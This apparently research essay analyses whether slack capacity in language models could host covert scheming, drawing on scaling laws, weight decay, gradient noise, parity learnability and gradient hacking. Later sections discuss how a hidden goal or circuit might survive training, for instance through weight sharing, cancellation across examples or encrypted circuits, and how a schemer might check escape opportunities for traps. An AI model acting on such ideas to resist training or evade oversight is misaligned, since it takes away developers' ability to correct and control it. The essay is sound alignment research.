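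A linear formula with as many adjustable coefficients as data points can generally fit any set of values, but the neural networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. Convolutional networks, which are suited to images, were the main exception. They fitted more correctly labelled images than they had parameters. Correct labels follow patterns, so a network can get many of them right without storing each one. With random labels, even these networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters.

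With correct labels, networks also fitted more images when each weight update used a small random sample rather than the whole dataset, although both methods had the same weights to adjust. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues concluded that standard networks waste parameters. Networks fitted more examples per adjustable parameter when training was confined to random combinations of their weights.

However, counting examples exaggerates the wasted capacity. The main image collection had ten classes, so a random label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A network that fitted one randomly labelled image per parameter would store about as many bits per parameter as the language models of Morris and colleagues. One network with 8-bit weights fitted one image for every four parameters, or about 0.8 bits per parameter, which is in line with the lowest estimate for small transformers. The results show that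 gradient descent leaves some capacity unused when it starts from random weights, but they don't measure how much a finished language model could still absorb.

### Compressibility and slack in the same models

If compressibility is evidence of usable slack, models that compress better should be able to learn more without losing old skills. No study seems to have tested this with both pruning and a penalty on forgetting. In the closest study, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of language models to 4 bits and, separately, retrained the same models on new data.

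In models with 60 million parameters, rounding the weights and retraining on new data both did more damage after longer training, over a range from 12 to 192 billion tokens. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours flat regions of the loss, reduced both kinds of damage. In models trained on 192 billion tokens and then retrained on computer code, it cut the rise in the original loss from 0.5 nats to 0.1, for the same loss on the code. After the longest training runs, the damage from rounding was a third to a half as large as without the method. In an existing model with a billion parameters, the same approach reduced the damage from rounding by 40% and from retraining on mathematics problems by 31%.

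The link between the two is easy to explain. Both rounding and retraining move the weights, and for small movements the loss on the old task rises by roughly

½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

so a flatter region makes both less harmful. But the flatter models had about the same representational room as the others, since their size was the same and their losses were similar. Watts and colleagues also did most of their retraining without a penalty on forgetting. Their results show that the ease of rounding a model goes with the ease of changing it safely, which is some support for the inference from compressibility, but they don't show how much the model could learn.

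In the fact-storage experiments in *Physics of Language Models*, however, rounding weights to 8 bits erased no stored facts, even in models at the limit of their capacity. These models could therefore be compressed by rounding without having usable slack for storage. Pruning might give a different result, because it removes whole weights that could otherwise take part in a computation.

A better experiment would use models of one size trained for different lengths of time, along with pairs of models that have equal loss but different compressibility, which sharpness-aware minimisation could provide. The experimenters would measure how many weights, neurons and layers they could remove from each model, and how coarsely they could round its weights, before its loss rose by 0.01 nats. They would then retrain intact copies on a new task, with several learning rates and penalty strengths, and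 record the most each could learn within the same 0.01-nat limit. They would also train other copies on the old text for the same number of steps, to measure how much the models could still improve on the old task.

The new tasks should include memorizing random sequences, which measures storage in bits, and a calculation with several serial steps, since storing and computing need different resources. The model should also produce the new answer while predicting ordinary text, so that both computations share a forward pass. Compressibility would be useful evidence of slack if the more compressible model in each equal-loss pair learned more. If both learned the same amount, compressibility would add no evidence beyond the model's size and loss.

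## What it costs to divert capacity from the trained task

A retraining test can't detect a rise in loss smaller than its tolerance, so a network that learns a new task within a limit of 0.01 nats may still do slightly worse on its original task. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data, so they can be used to estimate roughly how much the best attainable loss rises when a small share of the parameters is used for something other than the original task.

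### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters. It takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team then built according to the results. The law is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

This law has the same form as the law for compressed models, but without the compression multiplier. N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For N = 70 billion, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term (the second one) is 406.4/4,870, or 0.0835 nats.

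Diverting a share s of the parameters from the trained task multiplies the size term by (1 − s)^(−0.34). For small shares, loss therefore rises by about 0.34 × 0.0835 × s, or 0.028s. The table gives the rise in nats per token for models of three sizes.

| Share of parameters lost | 7 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
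| 10% | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.009 |

A test that tolerates a 0.02-nat increase in loss would miss the removal of 47% of the 70-billion-parameter model's parameters, even though removing any of them raises the loss. In the trillion-parameter model, a test with a tolerance of only 0.01 nats would miss the removal of half the parameters.

This fits the results of pruning. OLMo-3-32B, one of the most compressible models in the October 2026 measurements, had about 0.01 nats more loss on mathematics after 30% of its weights were removed. Under the Chinchilla law, shrinking a model that size by 30% would raise its loss by 0.014 nats. The two figures come from different kinds of text, so their closeness is partly luck.

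Carlsmith's 0.1% for a schemer's extra reasoning is a share of serial steps, so the scaling law can't be used to estimate its effect on loss. If it were a share of parameters, diverting them would raise the 70-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.00003 nats.

### How reliable are the constants?

The law compares models trained separately, each at its own size from the start. A computation that took over weights late in training would at first do more damage than the table shows, because the rest of the network would still depend on what those weights used to do. But it might do less damage if it could take scattered weights of little value. By the effective parameter count of sparse models, keeping half the weights at zero is like losing only 13% of the parameters. At 70 billion parameters, that would raise the loss by 0.004 nats, compared with 0.022 for removing half the parameters.

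The constants are also old, and the original fit had a mistake in it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and their own fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The size term hardly changed, although the data term changed a great deal. At 70 billion parameters, the size term is 0.0815 nats, so having 1% fewer parameters still raises the loss by about 0.0003 nats, and having half as many raises it by 0.022 nats.

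That agreement makes the estimated effect of diverting capacity look more certain than it is. The standard error of the size exponent is 0.02, and changing the exponent alone by that much would change the size term at 70 billion parameters by a factor of about 1.6. Errors in the other constants should offset some of this within the range of the data, but 70 billion is more than four times the size of the largest models in the fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) is about the general problem that different constants can fit the same runs about equally well.

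The form of the law may be wrong too. Because it has separate terms for size and data, it predicts that diverting a parameter raises the loss by the same amount after 20 tokens per parameter as after 17,000. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which a lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English and a heavily trained one could not. *Skaling* (2026) reports a law in which size and data interact. On one collection of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla law's. If the increase in loss depends on how long a model has trained, the table gives at best an average.

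Recent progress has also been faster than the standard scaling laws predict. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the evaluation group METR, used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that. Diverting half the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model would raise its loss by about as much as a year of progress lowered it at the earlier pace, and diverting 1% would undo about 16 hours of progress at the later pace.

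We can't tell from faster progress whether a parameter has become more or less valuable. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) attributes the faster progress to two years of delayed research reaching OpenAI's models at once. The chart shows the loss by date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for a version plotted against training compute. Even that version would not separate the effect of model size from the effects of better data and methods, and a new estimate of how much diverting capacity raises the loss would need that separation.

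### What a network gives up when it loses capacity

A scaling law puts a price on capacity without explaining what the network loses. For that, the clearest account is a toy model by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that a layer devotes to it,

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

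where w_i is the list of weights that carry feature i into the layer, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features that share one dimension equally have a capacity of 1/2 each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

The network in the toy model has fewer neurons than inputs and must compute a weighted sum of the inputs' squares. Each input is a feature, and its weight is its importance, v. At the lowest possible error, every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1 would benefit equally from slightly more capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if it would benefit more than this even at a capacity of 1, and it gets nothing if it would benefit less even at a capacity of 0.

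The exact split depends on how rare the features are. If each input is zero ten times in eleven, and otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative with a fixed size, the formula works out as

C = 1.25(v/t) − 0.25

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The threshold t takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. Take two neurons and four features with the importances below, for which t is 1.

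| Importance | Capacity | Value of capacity at the margin (squared error per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If another computation takes a tenth of a dimension, the best response is to leave the first feature unchanged and shrink the two middle ones to 0.45 each. The squared error then rises by about 0.2. The added error depends on the features that lose capacity, so it can be small even in a network that also does very valuable work.

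Losing capacity raises the loss less when the network has more neurons. With three neurons, each of the first three features has its own dimension, and losing a little capacity raises the loss by at most 0.72 per dimension. With five neurons and only four features, one dimension is literally spare. This happens only when the network already represents everything worth representing. The Chinchilla size term keeps shrinking as N grows, which suggests that language models have not reached that point.

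A covert computation that does not reduce the loss has a marginal value of zero, so the best allocation gives it no capacity while any useful feature still needs more. However, Scherlis and colleagues assumed that more capacity never hurts, and they solved for the best allocation instead of tracking how training approaches it. Small trained networks, with six features and three neurons, did allocate capacity much as the theory predicts. For inputs that are active most of the time, the theory predicts that features do not share dimensions. Each feature gets a full dimension or nothing, so a network with too few dimensions leaves some features out entirely.

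In large language models, the cost may be spread more evenly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) distinguishes two regimes in another toy model. When features share dimensions only a little, the loss comes from features the network has not learned. When they share heavily, the network represents nearly all of them and the loss comes from interference, which is inversely proportional to the layer's width. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent for width of 0.91 in open language models, close to the predicted 1.

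If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameters grow as the cube of the width, so an exponent of 0.91 for width becomes 0.30 for parameters, not far from Chinchilla's 0.34. On this account, removing 1% of a layer's width makes every feature about 1% noisier but doesn't eliminate any single skill. Shi and colleagues caution that the match supports one interpretation of the model's output layer and doesn't identify what causes the scaling in the rest of the network.

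### Weight decay

Training can also put pressure on unused capacity through forces that are not part of the task loss. With weight decay of strength c, each step changes a weight from w to

w − η(∂L/∂w) − ηcw

With η = 0.0003 and c = 0.1, a weight that doesn't affect the loss shrinks by 0.003% per step. It halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 5% of its original size after 100,000. A circuit's weights persist only if the task gradient counteracts this shrinkage.

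In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues dispute the idea that weight decay limits how much a network can hold. In their experiments, image classifiers trained with weight decay still reached zero error on their training data. In language models that see most of their text only once, they found no limiting effect, and decay worked like a change in the learning rate. Keeping weights small makes each training step a larger relative change, since a step of length 0.1 changes a set of weights of length 10 by 1% but one of length 5 by 2%. These language models reached a lower training loss with weight decay, whereas a reduction in useful capacity would have raised it.

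Other experiments support this. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that relatively strong weight decay considerably speeds up short training runs. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues found that models trained with stronger decay gained more from later training on new tasks, and sometimes overtook models that had started with a lower loss. Decay may therefore make a network's capacity easier to reuse.

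The weight decay term −ηcw shrinks an idle circuit's weights under either of the competing explanations for why decay helps useful networks. A circuit can avoid this shrinkage by sharing its weights with the ordinary task, as circuits in superposition do, because the task gradient then maintains the weights for both. But the circuit then can't change those weights freely.

### Noise that removes neurons

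Gradient descent estimates each slope from a small sample of data, and the errors in those estimates can simplify a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that training cannot leave certain arrangements of weights once it reaches them. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, the slopes for those weights are also zero on every sample, so the weights stay at zero. This assumes that the neuron outputs zero when its input sum is zero, as most do. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical.

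Noise can draw a network into these traps because the noise weakens as the network gets closer. Suppose each step multiplies a neuron's weights by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average change is zero, but one step up and one step down leave the weights at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of their original size. After fifty of each, the weights are at 61% of their original size.

Now suppose the neuron is useful, and the task gradient adds 0.3% growth per step. The factors become 1.103 and 0.903, whose product is 0.996, so the neuron still shrinks. It survives only if the growth exceeds about 0.5% per step. In the continuous version of this argument, a neuron collapses when

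μ < ζ²/2

where μ is its growth rate and ζ is the size of the noise. Here ζ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.005. Noise can thus remove a neuron that would have lowered the training loss.

Chen and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical neurons in two trained image classifiers. Higher learning rates, which amplify the noise in training, usually left fewer independent neurons, though changing the batch size had no simple effect. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where the number of channels (a convolutional network's counterpart of neurons) doubles from 256 to 512, which looks like real excess capacity. The experiments didn't include language models, whose residual connections make the conditions for this kind of collapse into near-identical neurons stricter.

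How much training weakens a covert circuit depends on how the circuit affects the output. A circuit that never affects the predictions has zero gradient on every sample, so it receives no gradient noise and only weight decay shrinks it. If a circuit instead shifts the predictions slightly, up on some tokens and down on others, it receives noise but no growth to offset it, so it meets the condition for collapse. Gradient descent then has trouble reusing the freed capacity, because two neurons that have become nearly identical separate very slowly.

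### Does so small a price matter?

One interpretation of a 0.0003-nat increase in loss is that it is too small to affect training, because each step is based on a noisy sample. Suppose the surprise varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and a batch has 4 million independent tokens. The average loss of a batch then varies by about 3/√4,000,000, or 0.0015 nats, which is five times the increase from diverting 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model. If this interpretation is right, training might not penalize a covert computation of this size.

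On the other reading, a push too weak to notice in one step adds up over many steps, because it always points the same way while the noise partly cancels. With invented numbers, suppose each step moves a weight by 0.000003 in the direction that returns capacity to the task, and noise moves it by 0.0003 in a random direction. After T steps, the push has moved the weight by an amount proportional to T, while the noise has typically moved it by an amount proportional to only √T.

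| Steps | Total drift | Typical total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.3 |

The drift catches up after (0.0003/0.000003)² = 10,000 steps. If the noise were a thousand times the drift, this would take a million. A run on 15 trillion tokens, with 4 million per step, has 3.75 million steps, so a constant push would win if it were at least about 1/1,900 of the noise. Larger batches would not change this much, because they make each step less noisy but leave fewer steps. (A real weight wouldn't travel as far as the last row suggests, since the slope changes as it moves.)

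The second reading better describes how training works. D'Angelo and colleagues treat it as normal for noise to dominate the average gradient, and networks learn anyway. But the calculation assumes a steady push, which a difference between the best loss with and without certain parameters doesn't guarantee. If a neuron in covert use could lower the loss by 0.0003 nats by learning some other feature, but small changes to its weights bring none of that reduction, the drift is zero, as it is for a dead neuron, and more training steps won't help.

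How the added loss is distributed over the text also matters. Two covert circuits could each add an average of 0.000005 nats per token, one by adding a little interference to every token and the other by displacing a feature that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million. Over 15 trillion tokens, each circuit adds 75 million nats. With the same standard deviation of 3 nats per token, chance variation over the whole run is about 12 million nats, so the total loss added by the first circuit is only about six times the noise.

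The displaced feature matters on just 15 million tokens. If its weights have no effect on other tokens, only those 15 million contribute noise, which comes to about 12,000 nats. The total increase in loss is more than 6,000 times that. So the fact that language models learn very rare facts doesn't prove that training would correct an equally small increase in loss spread over all tokens. A circuit that slightly blurred many features would be harder for gradient descent to remove than one that replaced a few, even if both raised the loss by the same amount.

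## Whether training would put covert computation in the slack

Even if a network has usable slack, training doesn't reward covert computation, so something else would have to produce it. The computation would then have to survive millions of updates.

### Computations that earn nothing until they are complete

Gradient descent doesn't build circuits that have no effect on the output, and it can build others only if small steps towards them lower the loss. Training can therefore fail to produce a computation that would be very useful once finished.

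The standard example is parity. The input is a list of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits in a secret set. Suppose the secret set is the first three bits, and a network has learned that the first two matter. It outputs x₁x₂, while the right answer is x₁x₂x₃. Since x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the network is right half the time, which is no better than chance. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same is true of any guess at the set that isn't exactly right.

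Networks can still learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to find two to four secret bits among 10 to 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. Blind search doesn't explain this, even though there are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits from 30, because it would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. The gradients at the start of training differed slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and training amplified the difference while the error rate stayed close to 50%. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning nothing.

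This faint signal gets weaker as the secret set grows. With 50 secret bits among 100, there are about 10²⁹ possible sets. If the set includes a fixed share of the bits, gradient methods can do no better than guessing unless their data or number of steps grows faster than any power of the number of bits. The network still has plenty of room to compute the answer, since a size proportional to the number of bits is enough.

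Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, attributed failures of this sort to gradients that contain too little information about the target, and not necessarily to bad local minima or saddle points. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found a geometric counterpart in a simplified kind of network. They proved that from any imperfect setting of its weights, some path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. But at one "halfway" setting, where the network gives odd and even a half each on every input, the ground is almost perfectly flat. Moving the weights a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times

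r^(n/2 + 1)

where n is the number of bits. With r = 0.1, the power is a billionth for 16 bits and 10⁻¹⁷ for 32.

A simpler calculation shows why training does so little to strengthen unfinished computations. Suppose a circuit has ten parts, each at a tenth of full strength, and its effect on the output is the product of those strengths. Strengthening one part then changes the output at a billionth (0.1⁹) of the rate in the finished circuit. Training would do even less to strengthen a covert computation, because it wouldn't reward the computation even when finished.

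Rewarding the intermediate steps removes the obstacle. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Huang, Zhu and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to find the parity of 16 secret bits among 30. At first the training text included the parities of pairs, of groups of four and of groups of eight. They then blanked out these intermediate results one level at a time. After the last stage, the network computed the answer in a single pass with 100% accuracy, and each layer handled one level. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer that first writes out its steps.

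Huang and colleagues made the task easier by fixing in advance which layer would handle which level. Even so, the contrast with direct training shows that having room to represent a computation differs from having slack that training can use, since a network of the same size could represent the answer all along. The contrast also limits what parity can show about scheming. A scheming model needs to understand its overseers, plan, and have some long-term goal, and ordinary tasks may reward the first two independently of scheming. The parity argument is strong if training would have to build a covert reasoner from nothing, but much weaker if training could assemble one from parts that already work.

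### Features that don't help with the next token

Language models compute some features that are useless for predicting the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces such features to two sources. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes a feature at one position and uses it, through attention, to make later predictions. The other is circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that helps at one position also runs at positions where it is useless.

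One of Rofin and colleagues' tasks requires pre-caching to do well. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. The network must therefore record during the random half whether the previous token was "A", although this doesn't help it predict the random tokens. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradients that flow from later tokens to earlier ones, their two-layer networks could not learn the task.

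Rofin and colleagues then studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the model could ignore them when predicting the next move. It still represented them, though less accurately than the others. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training run with the same data and split every update according to where its gradient came from. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each source contributed to representing the two kinds of square, in arbitrary units.

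| Source of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Total | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For the squares that didn't affect the next move, most of the signal came from circuit sharing, and the contribution from predicting that move was indistinguishable from zero.

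Each of these features lowers the loss at some other position, so training rewards it, even though it looks unrewarded if one considers only a single token. In small language models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The results therefore don't show that training would build a circuit that doesn't lower the loss at any position.

They do show that a model routinely runs circuits when the task doesn't need them. If a planning circuit helped with one token in a thousand, the same weights would still process the other 999, and some of that processing might be available for something else.

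Rofin and colleagues found little sign that models already use the slack for hidden planning. They removed features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered most for later tokens contributed less than others to predicting the text up to five tokens ahead. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the model's ability to predict ahead comes from overlap between the features that different positions need. The study covered only one small model and short distances, so it doesn't rule out longer plans in larger models.

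### Reusing a planner

The most plausible way for covert reasoning to arise uses machinery that training has already built. A model that can write a large program or negotiate a contract has to work out which actions lead to a goal. Pointing the same process at a different goal requires no second planner. (An adding circuit that learned only from single-digit sums may likewise handle 10 + 2 without any new parts.)

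Carlsmith gives a rough way to estimate the size of such a pointer. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, that could serve as goals. Fifty bits can label each one uniquely, so at one bit per parameter, the pointer takes 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Under the Chinchilla law, having 50 fewer parameters would raise such a model's loss by less than a trillionth of a nat per token.

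Any network can spare 50 parameters, including one that engineers can't compress at all. Low compressibility would therefore not rule out scheming.

Low storage requirements don't explain why the pointer would change. Carlsmith discusses two ways this could happen. A model may acquire a long-term goal before it understands how its developers train it, because that goal produces good enough results. Or its goal may still be imperfect when it begins to understand its training, and changing that goal into one that motivates scheming may be the easiest way for training to improve its scores. In the second case, training indirectly rewards scheming, because a schemer tries hard to score well.

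Gradient descent has to make that change in small steps, and each step must improve the score. Carlsmith considers a model that wants gold coins within the current task and would become a schemer if it wanted them for all time. Caring about the next hour, then the next day, then the next year may not raise the score at each step. Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection to the second route, but doubts that it is decisive, since a network with so many weights may offer gradual paths that are hard to imagine. The objection is weaker against the first route, where the model acquires the goal before it starts scheming.

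### Random drift

Noise moves weights even where the loss is flat, but it is very unlikely to build anything complicated. If a circuit depended on 100 independent yes-or-no choices, a random arrangement would get them all right about once in 10³⁰ tries. Barak and colleagues similarly point out that a randomly initialised network's chance of even roughly matching a given parity shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits.

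Chance could more easily change the goal a model plans toward than build the ability to plan, particularly because scheming doesn't require any specific goal. If one goal in ten would motivate scheming, a random change of goal has a one-in-ten chance of landing on one. But a goal that guides a working model isn't free to drift at first, since a change that made the model perform worse would raise the loss.

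A model's goal can drift more freely once the model is scheming. Carlsmith notes that every schemer tries to do well in training, whatever it ultimately wants, so its goal might "float around" among goals that lead to the same behaviour. The model could therefore keep scheming while its goal changes. A model that foresaw this would have less to gain from scheming to protect its current goal.

### Would training erase a harmful circuit?

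Some researchers worry that a covert circuit that sometimes makes the output worse could protect itself by steering the training updates, which they call gradient hacking. Beren Millidge argued against this idea in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post for the AI safety company Conjecture.

Millidge mainly argues that gradient descent adjusts every weight on the path from the circuit to the loss at the same time, including the circuit's internal weights, the connections that bring information in, the connections that carry its results out and the parts of the network that respond to those results. The prospect of a lower loss later can't protect the circuit, because each update depends only on the current slopes. Gradient descent will also remove part of the circuit even if doing so badly damages the network's performance, and then repair the damage.

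In a small example, training shrinks a circuit's output weight much faster than its internal weight. The circuit has an internal weight a and an output weight c, and it adds ac to a number that should be zero. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is ac² with respect to a and a²c with respect to c. When a = 1 and c = 0.1, these slopes are 0.01 and 0.1, so relative to its size, the output weight shrinks a hundred times as fast. With small steps, a² − c² stays constant, so by the time c reaches zero, a has fallen only to √0.99, or about 0.995.

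Training has stopped this circuit from affecting the output but has not removed it. The circuit no longer increases the loss, and the gradient stops acting on it, so only weight decay and drift can erode it. Millidge's argument therefore gives much stronger reason to expect harmful effects to disappear than to expect inactive circuits to disappear.

*Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports an attempt by a group at EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, to design a network that would be a counterexample to Millidge's kind of argument. The group found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. They wanted one part of the network to distort the output unless another part improved at its own task. The distorting part would have to resist being changed by gradients while still passing them to the other part. The only easy protection they found was to multiply a part's output by zero,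 which shields the part from gradients but also stops it from affecting anything.

A commenter on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggested using two copies of the same circuit, either of which would be enough, so that changing one weight would make no difference. A reply proved that this shields both copies from training only if their combined result doesn't depend on what they compute when they agree. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the copies and C(f₁, f₂) the result of combining them. If neither copy receives a gradient whenever the two agree, then ∂C/∂f₁ and ∂C/∂f₂ are both zero at every point where f₁ = f₂. Their sum is the slope of C when both copies change together, so C has the same value whatever the copies agree on.

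The proof requires protection at every value, but a circuit might need it only at one. Suppose C is f₁ + f₂, capped at 1, and both copies output 1. Their sum is 2, so a small change to either or both has no effect. The copies still control the result, because it would fall below 1 if both dropped below a half. However, this does not protect the weight that carries the result to the rest of the network. If the result is harmful, gradient descent will shrink that weight and so remove the effect of both copies, as in the example with a and c.

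The limited evidence from real models favours Millidge. According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, several hundred steps of further training can undo even properties that developers had trained to resist change. Developers can train hidden behaviours into a model, which shows that the model has room for such behaviours when training rewards them, but not that they would arise spontaneously.

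Millidge lists some ways real training departs from the ideal. For example, most training runs cap the size of the gradient, so a circuit with enormous weights might take a very long time to erode. Weight decay weakens this defence, because it shrinks large weights by the same percentage as small ones. A circuit might also raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so the updates cancel. Developers could look for most of these tricks by monitoring gradients and curvature, but Millidge thinks cancellation across examples would be hard to detect.

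Reinforcement learning is a larger exception. Millidge's argument assumes the model can't influence its future training data. But in reinforcement learning, the model trains on the results of its own actions, so it might avoid actions that would lead to an unwelcome update. This matters for current models, whose training usually includes reinforcement learning.

### Rare, entangled and encrypted circuits

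A circuit that rarely harms the output gets little gradient on average, though the inputs that trigger the harm may still appear millions of times in training. But if a circuit is triggered only by a real chance to escape, and no such chance comes up in training, the part that would act never affects the loss, so only weight decay and drift weaken it.

Sharing weights with useful work protects covert computation from training more reliably. Suppose a single weight w serves a prediction with loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and also drives a side effect that adds 0.005w² to the loss. The total loss is lowest at about w = 0.99. Training therefore removes only about 1% of the side effect, because removing more would increase the prediction loss by more than it reduced the loss from the side effect.

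In a large network, other weights may cancel the side effect without disturbing the prediction. The side effect stays protected only if no small change anywhere in the network can remove it and leave the prediction intact. The shared circuits in the superposition constructions don't meet that condition, because a later layer can read one circuit's result without reading the other's.

A commenter in the LessWrong dispute over spare neurons imagined an extreme case, a network whose weights run a program under homomorphic encryption. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without decrypting anything on the way. Almost any small change to the program would turn its answers into nonsense, so if the program also made good predictions, it seems gradient descent could not remove a hidden, unwanted goal separately from the useful computation.

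The commenter offered this only as proof that such structures can exist, and agreed that training was unlikely to produce one. Encryption works on exact bits, whereas weights vary continuously, so the commenter added noise and limited each neuron's value to make the neuron behave like a bit. The reply was that the network would start memorising the inputs on which the encrypted program did badly. Corrections stored outside the program could then remove much of its harmful effect without changing the program itself. The defender of the original post still conceded that a hidden goal might persist this way if one ever arose.

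The brittleness that protects the encrypted program would also make it very hard to build. If every small change to the finished program ruins it, every slightly incomplete version is also ruined, so gradient descent cannot reach it gradually, which is a more severe form of the parity problem.

But a circuit that is easy for training to build can later become hard to change. In the proof by Huang and colleagues, the gradient on each layer becomes extremely small once that layer gives the right answers, and rounding the weights after each step then freezes the layer. They chose the network's functions to make this happen, and training had rewarded every layer while it was learning. Ordinary training could similarly leave a useful planner hard to change. It would be much harder for a planner to become this stable without ever having been useful.

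### What follows for the speed argument

If training builds only what lowers the loss, whether at the current token or another one, then a separate covert reasoner is unlikely to appear in any network, however much slack it has. The speed argument is then unnecessary against this kind of schemer, because training would not build the covert reasoning even if spare parallel capacity let it run with no speed penalty.

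Those who think that rare or entangled circuits can survive training have a better case that such circuits would persist than that they would form. An idle circuit doesn't slow the ordinary task, so the speed argument gives no reason to expect training to remove it. But to argue that scheming would result, they still have to explain how a circuit complex enough to plan formed without being useful.

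Reusing an existing planner avoids that problem and requires negligible extra storage. The speed argument then concerns the planner's time, which may not be negligible. While the planner works out whether an apparent chance to escape is a trap, the model can't fully use the same neurons in the same layers for a programming problem. On Carlsmith's figures, ten steps take 0.1% of the computation. If the ordinary task needed the planner on only 5% of tokens and the scheming fell on tokens at random, scheming would displace an average of 0.005% of the computation, and a schemer that chose easy moments could displace less.

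The speed argument still mostly holds when the task is hard and the monitoring is close, because the planner then has little idle time and checking for traps takes longer. Carlsmith suggests that developers could deliberately strengthen this effect by putting models under more time pressure. That could discourage scheming that reuses the task's own planner, whereas removing spare weights would leave the planner intact.
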